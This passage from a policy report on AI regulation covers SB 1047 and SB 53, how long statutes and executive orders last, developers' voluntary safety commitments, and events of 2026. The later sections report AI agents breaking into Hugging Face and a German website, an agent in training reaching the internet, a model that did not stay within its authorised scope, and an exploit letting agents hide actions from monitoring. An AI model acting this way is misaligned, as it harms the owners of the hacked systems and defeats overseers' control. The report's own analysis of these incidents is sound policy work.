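The bill added a management-based rule to this duty. Before training, a developer had to write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer also had to publish a redacted version and its test results, pay for a yearly audit, and keep the ability to shut down the copies of the model it controlled. A court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how good the protocol was and whether the company had followed it. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" of safety, a stricter standard that legislators dropped in a round of amendments largely proposed by Anthropic.

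Thezvi points out that American negligence law already requires reasonable care from anyone whose product might hurt people. On this view, the bill mainly added transparency, along with clear authority for the state's Attorney General to sue. If so, developers still had a duty of care after Governor Newsom's veto, but courts would have to interpret it without published protocols or audits.

Newsom did not reject binding rules when he vetoed SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed, quotes him as agreeing that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". He objected that SB 1047 did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. The July 2025 draft of SB 53, a management-based rule, kept the requirement to publish a protocol but set no particular standard for it.

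*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, proposes that legislators start by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, such as keeping their systems safe and secure. A regulator would closely watch how each company interpreted them while urgently building expertise. As good practice became clear, the requirements would become more specific. The paper considers how specific the requirement should be, and who should write it, for each of nine safety practices, including tests for dangerous capabilities and protection of model files. The answers can differ, so a company could face a detailed rule on security and a loose one on testing.

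The paper's case for starting with broad principles assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. Under those conditions, a detailed rule could soon be out of date or lead companies to treat compliance as a formality. Research on older industries offers some support. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, conclude that rules requiring firms to do their own planning can work when firms differ and regulators find results hard to monitor. Stavins and Miller add that these rules work best when planning reliably reduces the risk. That seems true of solvents, but nobody yet knows how far it is true of frontier models.

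The case against a general duty of reasonable care is that courts usually define such care by what careful firms do, and only a few companies do work comparable to an AI developer's. The obvious benchmark would be those companies' own safety frameworks, which would give each a reason to write a modest one. If several relaxed theirs together, the legal standard could fall too. Courts can require more than an industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, though few tugs carried them. But radios were already on sale and plainly useful. A court could require an AI developer to run a test that its competitors already run, though it would struggle to name a precaution that no one has yet invented, just as OSHA struggles when it cannot point to a feasible remedy.

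An open duty on AI therefore seems likely to start in the bottom row of the table, with a range so wide that companies gain little from extra effort. The main reason to combine the duty with published protocols, audits and a regulator's guidance is that they would narrow this range. The gains from Schuett and colleagues' sequence depend on the regulator learning fast enough to narrow it, and the FSA's experience shows the risk of adopting broad principles before supervision is strong.

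### Whether a vague duty binds before harm

The law often lets regulators enforce a vague duty before anyone is hurt. OSHA can cite an employer for a hazard that has not yet injured anyone. In a 1993 British case, inspectors had found that cooling towers at London's Science Museum posed a risk from the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. The Court of Appeal held that exposing the public to a risk was enough for a conviction, so the prosecution did not need to show that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. British inspectors can also order dangerous work to stop immediately.

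Penalties imposed after harm can still change what people do beforehand. The National Academies give the example of a cleaner putting a sign beside a wet floor. No rule has to require the sign, because the building's owner wants to avoid paying if someone slips and breaks a hip.

The sign example works because the owner could afford to pay the claim. Suppose instead that a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. It has no financial reason to spend $200 million on a precaution that would remove the risk, even though the public would gain five times that amount. The objection is therefore right about incentives when the potential harm is catastrophic, even where it is wrong about the law.

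A duty on AI developers therefore depends heavily on enforcement before anything goes wrong, and SB 1047's final version was weak there. Amendments limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk. The fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or $10 million for a $100 million model, on top of damages. Without harm or imminent risk, the Attorney General could only seek a court order to make the company comply. The amendments also removed a proposed state agency for frontier models, leaving a nine-member board to regulate audits and issue guidance that companies were free to ignore. To stop a dangerous release, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable, relying mainly on the developer's own test results.

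## How long statutes, agency rules and executive orders last

Statutes are harder to repeal than agency rules or executive orders. The usual argument for passing one is that it will outlast the officials in office, while a threat or an executive order may not. But governments can weaken a statute without repealing it. Enforcing a duty before anything goes wrong depends on officials who want to enforce it, and elections can replace them. Many executive orders and agency rules, meanwhile, have lasted for decades because nobody cared enough to undo them.

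### How a government undoes each one

| Instrument | How to undo it | How to weaken it without undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The next president signs another order | Officials stop acting on it |
| Agency rule | The agency writes a new rule, a court strikes down the old one, or Congress cancels it soon after the agency finishes it | The agency grants waivers, postpones deadlines or stops inspecting |
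| Statute | The legislature passes another statute, or a court strikes the law down | The legislature postpones it, cuts its penalties or withholds money, or the agency does little |

An American executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal officials. It can impose duties on companies only where an existing statute allows this. A president can revoke a predecessor's order simply by issuing a new one, according to a post on the regulatory law blog Notice & Comment. Courts offer little protection. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript, says that the law used to challenge agency decisions does not cover executive orders, and that few people can show the personal stake a court requires to hear a case.

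An agency that wants to drop a rule generally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that will satisfy a judge. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Two years later the Supreme Court rejected the cancellation, partly because the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. The government then phased in a new requirement starting with the 1987 model year, and in 1991 Congress passed a statute requiring airbags.

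The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a quicker way to cancel a recent rule, with simple majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law permits it. If an agency finishes a rule in roughly the last five months of a president's term, the next Congress can still cancel it, as happened to the overdraft rule. Chang and colleagues found that the average successful proposal takes 21 months to become a rule, so an agency that wants to avoid this risk should publish its proposal by about the autumn of a president's second year. Keeping a rule pending to encourage voluntary effort leaves the agency less time to finish it before that risk begins.

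Congress can repeal a statute only by passing another one, which usually takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. *Undoing Past Policies*, by the political scientist Jordan Ragusa, gives other reasons repeal is hard. Legislators writing a new law can trade provisions until they have a majority, but a strict repeal offers only a choice between the law and whatever came before it. People who benefit from the law lobby to keep it, and the party that passed it does not want to give its rivals a victory. In an analysis of every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years, Ragusa and his co-author Nathaniel Birkhead found that repeals were less likely to pass than any other type of bill.

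Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) found that Congress repeals laws in bursts, when a united party takes power after a long time in the minority. The Republicans who won Congress in 1994 repealed the national speed limit, a safety law that had been in force for two decades.

### How often it happens

*Between Two Fires* finds that presidents later altered half of the executive orders issued between 1949 and 2013, revoking 31%, amending 21% and superseding 9%, with some overlap. Much of this was routine cleanup. In 1986 a single order revoked more than 360 others that the White House called obsolete or inactive. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* reports that presidents reversed orders at almost the same rate whether their predecessor was from the other party or their own, perhaps because most orders are routine.

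*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) uses survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live, to study how long executive orders last. *Between Two Fires* builds on her work and finds that presidents change fewer orders when they face a hostile or united Congress or an unhappy public. These obstacles matter most for large changes, such as revoking an order.

Average lifespans are a poor guide to how long contested orders last. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, and Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's. Donald Trump revoked 11 of Obama's when he took office in 2017. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, he revoked 78 of Joe Biden's orders and memoranda. The survival studies stop in 2013, so they probably understate the risk that a contested order will be revoked today.

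Ragusa studied landmark laws from 1951 to 2006 and estimated the chance that Congress would repeal at least one major provision. According to Good Authority, the chance in each two-year Congress rises to about 13% ten years after a law passes, then falls to perhaps 3% after 40 years. Fewer than half of landmark laws would therefore lose a major provision within ten years, since even a constant 13% chance would produce a share of only about half.

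These figures do not show that statutes last much longer than orders, but the comparison is not like for like. Ragusa's laws were all important enough to attract opposition, while most executive orders were not. He also counted a law as repealed if it lost one major provision. In 2010 he put the chance of this happening to Obama's health care law at between 52% and 69%, depending on which party held power. Congress has since repealed several parts of the law, including a long-term care insurance scheme and a tax on expensive health plans, and cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero. But its main structure survived in 2017, when Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers and had campaigned on repeal for years.

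Smaller federal programmes are less secure. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) followed domestic programmes created from 1971 on and found that many did not last. A programme was more likely to end if the parties' strength in Congress had shifted since its creation.

None of these studies shows how much difference passing a law makes, because a popular policy might have been adopted later anyway. *How long do policy changes matter*, an economist's summary of his own research, addresses this by comparing policies that American states narrowly approved in referendums with ones they narrowly rejected. The data cover more than 800 policies since 1900. A century after the vote, just under 80% of the approved policies were in place, compared with just under 40% of the rejected ones, so passing a policy raised its chance of being in force by about 40 percentage points.

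Policies most likely last because people stop paying attention to them. The study found no sign that policies created their own support over time, and policies that attracted more interest after the vote lasted less well. This suggests that AI laws may be less durable, since interest in AI will probably grow. When Congress rejects a policy, it often passes a weaker version later, so the gain from winning the first vote may be smaller in Congress than in the states. The study counts a policy as surviving if some version of it is in effect, so a surviving policy may not be enforced.

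### The Clean Power Plan

In 2015 the EPA finished the Clean Power Plan, which was meant to cut carbon dioxide from American power plants to 32% below its 2005 level by 2030. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016, six years before companies first had to comply. Trump's EPA repealed it in 2019 and issued a much weaker rule. An appeals court threw out both the repeal and the replacement in January 2021, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that Congress had not given the EPA the power to write a plan of this kind.

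By then the power industry had already passed the target, even though the plan had never been in force. In 2019, 11 years ahead of schedule, the industry's emissions were about a third below the 2005 level.

Some owners may have closed coal plants sooner because they expected the rule, but cheap natural gas was replacing coal anyway, wind and solar power were getting cheaper with help from federal tax credits, and demand for electricity had stopped growing. When the EPA repealed the plan, it estimated that emissions would be about the same with or without it. The case is better evidence that the target was modest than that the threat worked. A binding plan would still have stopped emissions from rising above the target again if demand recovered or gas became expensive.

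The EPA's defeat in court matters more for AI regulation than the emissions do. The EPA had relied on a few words in a 1970 law that Congress wrote with other problems in mind. If an agency tried to regulate advanced AI under an old statute, its rule could also fail in court, even if every later president supported it.

### Statutes that stay on the books

Legislators often weaken a law after the crisis that produced it has faded. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 subjected banks with more than $50 billion in assets to stricter supervision. In 2018, close to the peak of Ragusa's curve, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers, the Fed's own supervisors and the looser standards that followed the 2018 law.

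Officials can also leave a law in place but stop funding its enforcement. Congress designed the CFPB to draw its budget from the Federal Reserve so that later Congresses could not easily cut off its money. In July 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. Later that year the bureau announced that it would stop requesting the money, because its lawyers had concluded that the Federal Reserve was "unprofitable" and so could not provide any. By the end of September 2026 a federal court in Oregon had ruled, in a suit brought by states, that the director must request the funds, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). In the meantime, banks had reason to expect fewer inspections.

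*Executive action that lasts* notes that political fights over how to carry out a law can steer it away from the purpose set out in its text. A firm that responds to enforcement, as the paper mills did, will notice this change long before anyone repeals the law.

Postponing a duty is another way to weaken a law, and it is easy to defend because the duty formally remains. In 2025 the EU allowed carmakers that would have missed that year's stricter CO2 target to average their results over three years.

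### What has happened to AI rules

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department how they protected the model and what their safety tests had found. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

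Some of the executive order's effects lasted. California's legislators used the same threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up in 2023 to test models, continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But a president's signature was enough to end the federal reporting duty, which supports the argument for statutes.

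State laws have been harder for Washington to remove. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. By November, Republican leaders were again looking for a bill that could carry similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

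Trump then acted against state AI laws himself, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws, including Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, replied that the commission has no power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By the end of November 2026 no court had ruled on either the task force's challenges or the commission's theory.

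Trump's order may nonetheless have had an effect in Colorado, whose legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024. The law aimed mainly to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. On May 14, 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice, which EPIC said removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not be the main reason for the change, since Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original, and legislators had already postponed its start from February to June 2026, months before Trump's order. The original law stayed on the books longer than Biden's order did, but it never took effect and so never placed a duty on companies, as Biden's order had.

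Other state laws have held up so far, against challenges that xAI brought without the task force:

- In Minnesota, xAI sued five days before a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images was due to take effect. A judge refused in September 2026 to block the ban, mainly because the company had waited so long, and AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI has appealed.
- In California, a judge refused to block a law that makes companies disclose what is in their training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* covers the state's defence of that decision on appeal.

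These were early rulings on whether to suspend the laws, so the companies could still win.

The European Union's experience is closer to Colorado's. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or built into medical devices. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, arguing that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The amending law moved the dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline.

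A company that had spent two years preparing gained little over one that had bet on a delay, and both will remember this the next time the EU sets a deadline. The amendment also tightened the law by banning, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It left in place the AI Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025.

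### What protects a rule

Political scientists mention organised beneficiaries more than any other protection against reversal. Ragusa argues that repealing a benefit is unpopular because a small group loses a lot while everyone else gains a little. *Persistent unilateral action* argues similarly that executive actions can endure if they strengthen the groups they help. But beneficiaries could not fully protect the clean energy subsidies of 2022. Ragusa expected these to have a good chance of surviving, partly because 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders not to end them prematurely. In July 2025 Congress cut many of them short, through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Subsidies for nuclear power and battery storage fared better than those for wind, solar and electric cars.

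Unlike subsidies, AI safety laws put most of the cost on a few developers and spread the benefits across the whole public, so by Ragusa's reasoning they are among the easier laws to weaken. A safety law might be harder to weaken if it gave some businesses a reason to defend it, for instance by requiring developers to hire outside auditors.

A rule is also more likely to last once companies have paid to comply with it. In 2011 the EPA finished a rule limiting mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. The Supreme Court found in 2015 that the agency should have considered the cost first, but by then most plants had already complied or closed. When Trump's EPA later reconsidered the rule's legal basis, the industry, which estimated that it had spent more than $18 billion on compliance, asked the agency to leave the limits in place. Companies did not want rivals to avoid the same expense,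 and many were recovering the money from customers. The EPA withdrew its legal justification for the rule in 2020 but kept the limits.

This protection will be weaker for AI. A developer's main compliance costs under current laws are staff and documents, which it could cut within months of a repeal. Money spent on security systems and testing facilities is harder to recover, but current laws require little such spending.

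Third, a duty is better protected when several jurisdictions impose it, because a developer that sells in California, New York and the EU gains little if only one of them repeals its law. The trade group CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State governments also defend their own powers. Attorneys general from 26 states, of both parties, asked Congress in September 2026 not to override state AI laws. The National Governors Association made a similar request in November, as PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports. Florida, under a Republican governor, has been among the states most aggressive toward AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

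But one federal statute could displace all the American state laws at once, and the protection would then be only as good as that statute. The November 2026 elections made a sweeping version less likely, at least for the next two years. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers and that the leading House bill is being reworked to override only state laws weaker than its own. Even a narrower federal law could stop states from responding to new risks. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed three-year bar on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

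## AI developers while legislation was pending, 2023–2026

If the threat of legislation were the main reason AI developers took precautions, their effort should have grown in 2023 and 2024, while the Biden administration wrote its executive order and California debated SB 1047. It should have shrunk in 2025, when federal policy turned against regulation, and grown again in 2026, when Congress took up regulation again. Developers' promises roughly follow this pattern, but what they spent and gave up, as far as outsiders can see, follows it much less closely.

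### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to look for dangerous capabilities in new models, protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and publish each model's limitations. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation covering the same issues took effect, whereas the European carmakers had offered theirs as a substitute for a law.

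The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so signing required nothing new of a company until it built one. The White House set up no way to check whether companies complied. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The 16 signatories averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on that measure.

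A company that scored zero may have done the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail. Some signatories also train few models of their own. The bigger problem is that the scores have no baseline. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. Several of them had safety teams before they signed, so they were probably already doing more than the other signatories.

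In the same month, OpenAI made a more expensive promise, to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the research team, which OpenAI had by then disbanded, had never received that share. Also in May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

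### SB 1047 as a threat

California's SB 1047 was the most specific regulatory threat in the United States during this period, because developers could read the bill and estimate what compliance would cost. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

The companies' most visible response was lobbying. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic, which had won many of the amendments it sought, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly urged him to sign it.

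The best candidate for an attempt to forestall regulation came in the week the California bill passed, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the federal AI Safety Institute test their models before release. The agreement supported OpenAI's argument at the time that the federal government, rather than California, should handle frontier safety. However, the institute would have wanted access even without the bill. Testing also continued after the veto, and the institute published its first results, on a Claude model, seven weeks later, in November 2024. This is a point in favour of voluntary action, though letting officials run tests for a few days is a small burden for a developer.

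### The frameworks that followed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the veto. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, when a federal law was about as unlikely as it had been at any point since 2023. The Seoul deadline explains the timing much better than any American bill. The EU's AI Act probably contributed too, because its duties for general-purpose models were months away and a company selling in Europe would need something like a framework to comply.

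By the end of 2025, twelve companies had frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the French non-profit SaferAI, scored them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing score on every criterion would score 54%.

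Part of the shortfall exists because nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks. But the widest gap was in governance, meaning who decides and who checks, where the best practices combined score 75%, against a median of 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which requires no scientific advance. The 54% is still a generous estimate of what is feasible, because it combines the strongest commitments of twelve companies. The scores also measure written commitments, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse than its score.

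Stelling and colleagues found that no company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which the Seoul signatories had promised to do in similar terms. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. Several judged risk relative to what competitors were doing, which could allow them all to relax their standards together. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

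Some developers also appeared to relax their safety efforts in 2025. In April OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its safety report weeks later, saying that the first release had been experimental. Yet Anthropic introduced its strictest safeguards so far on May 22, the day the House passed its moratorium on state AI laws.

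### How a voluntary policy worked inside Anthropic

Anthropic added those safeguards because its 2023 policy required them once the company could no longer rule out that a model would help a novice make biological or chemical weapons. Holden Karnofsky helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea of such policies and later joined Anthropic to work on its own policy. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives the most detailed inside account of what the policy changed.

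Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak (to trick into giving help they should refuse) on these subjects than they would otherwise have been. Researchers prioritized classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, largely because the policy created pressure to do so. Much of the work was coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and keep them inexpensive to run, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and companies that resold the models had to run the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities, but a public goal backed by leadership made it hard for any of them to neglect the work. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

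He thinks the policy had mixed effects on security. It led to more investment, but staff concentrated on a few measures against the theft of model weights, such as limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. He worries that this took effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected against a wider range of threats.

Karnofsky thought the next level of safeguards in Anthropic's policy did more harm than good. Most people took the policy to mean that more capable models would need protection from the spies of hostile states, and he saw no way to achieve this in about two years without stopping development, possibly for years. A finding that a model needed this protection could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the capabilities in question, although he doesn't think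 the company made unreasonable decisions as a result.

He concludes that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The penalty in the 1970 Clean Air Act was too severe to be credible. When a company does its own testing, a severe penalty gives it a reason to avoid finding problems.

His account should be discounted somewhat because he had argued for about a year for the February 2026 revision, which dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally, so he had reason to dwell on the old policy's faults. For the same reason, his praise for that policy is more persuasive. He denies that fading hopes of regulation prompted the revision. But he opposed a unilateral pause partly because competitors would continue, and a binding law would have removed that objection.

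Karnofsky's account suggests that the threat of regulation can have a delayed effect. Companies wrote the first safety policies in 2023, when many people expected regulation, and Anthropic's policy was still leading to new work in 2025, when few people expected it. Karnofsky hoped regulators would treat such policies as a floor, but it is unclear how much the prospect of a law influenced Anthropic's decision to adopt one.

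### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a hacking test. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models later that month. Both companies then stopped some of their work, and OpenAI stopped more after another incident in September. In June the government had already forced Anthropic to suspend its best models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Developers therefore knew that officials could stop a model without a new statute.

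| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its most advanced models | Nearly three weeks in June | Government pressure |
| OpenAI | Training meant to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until August 28 | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training exercises | Several weeks for the training, announced August 31 | Break-ins by its own models |
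| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days from September 20 | An agent in training reached the internet |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, as the Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 | Internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

Unlike most commitments since 2023, these measures required real sacrifices, though modest ones. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days, under 7% of a year, and staff could do other work in the meantime.

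The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these, cut off internet access, and resumed training on October 1. Earlier in the year, it had also let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, review its internal systems. The reviewers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched the holes affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

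### From a Senate bill to a White House accord

While OpenAI was making these decisions, the threat of a federal law rose and then collapsed. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. They were discussing a duty of care and whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof of reasonable precautions (Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). By September 16, there was almost no chance of action before the November elections (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). By September 29, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Two days later, a Republican objection blocked a separate bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore,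 *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on September 9, when a bill still looked likely. According to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, it wanted common testing standards, independent assessment and compulsory incident reporting, and it endorsed four California bills, some of which it had lobbied against. A company that expects a law has reason to shape it rather than only oppose it, and a federal statute might also replace a growing number of state ones. OpenAI wanted the rules to cover only the few companies with the most powerful models, but critics close to the White House still thought the companies were seeking to raise costs for smaller competitors.

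On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page with no enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers:

1. controls during training and deployment, including measures to keep models from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team to check that the controls work;
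3. outside auditors to check them independently;
4. an independent committee of the board to review the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The derivatives dealers' 1995 agreement was similar but stronger in one respect, because the dealers reported to federal agencies, while the Accord's audit reports go to the company's own board. The government that received the promises was also unlikely to threaten regulation. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force, but it had not done so by early December.

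The Senate talks had stalled before anyone signed the Accord, so the Accord did not cause the stall. It may have helped opponents of a bill argue that Congress could wait.

Earlier White House talks were less public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met the largest developers in August about a framework for frontier models, which the government kept private, and that smaller companies complained. This is the accountability problem that Álvarez Ugarte associates with informal pressure.

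### Why the companies acted

The incidents explain the pauses best, while Congress's timetable fits them poorly. The pauses at OpenAI followed specific failures, and in September the company stopped work, repaired the weaknesses it found and started again. That pause began four days after Everett and Gold reported that the legislative window had essentially shut, and reports that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came as the Senate talks stalled.

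The effect of a threatened law is hard to separate from the effect of incidents, because incidents lead to bills. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, two House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). A company may also pause because it fears what Congress would do after the next incident, even when the current bill is dead.

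Commercial risk was probably the main reason the release was shelved. Few businesses would want an agent that ignores the limits they set for it, and an agent that hacks a stranger's computers could lead to lawsuits. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, and investors dislike such surprises. The planned share sales also gave the companies a reason to keep quiet, and OpenAI officials knew for weeks that agents had taken over a German website before this became public. The Federal Trade Commission added pressure by investigating several developers for unfair or deceptive practices under existing law.

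The evidence for staff pressure is weaker. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and his post spread widely just before OpenAI called for regulation. But Anthropic had already announced its pauses, and no company has said that staff pressure made it act. Karnofsky's account suggests that staff have a subtler influence, by making it embarrassing for colleagues to neglect a goal the company has announced.

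The threat of a law is a more plausible explanation for the companies' public commitments than for the pauses. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senate Democrats promised early legislation after their party's victory in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. One month after the election, the companies that had signed the Accord agreed to dates for carrying it out.

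CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The new Congress convenes between those two deadlines, so the companies will have something to show it. The timing may be a coincidence, since any agreement needs a timetable. Companies can also meet these deadlines with little effort, because a firm can hire an auditor without giving it much access. It will be more telling if a company delays a model because of an auditor's findings while no bill is close to passing.

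## Frontier AI laws and what developers changed

Most of the companies that signed the Accord already had legal duties to manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 had applied in California for nine months, and the EU's AI Act had applied to developers of general-purpose models for more than a year. Unlike the Accord, both laws carry fines. But they let each company decide most of how it will manage the risks, so the fines are mainly for breaking commitments the companies wrote themselves.

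### What the laws require

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. They include how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects model weights. The company must then follow its framework. The California Legislature also requires it to:

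- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses;
- report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
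- refrain from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

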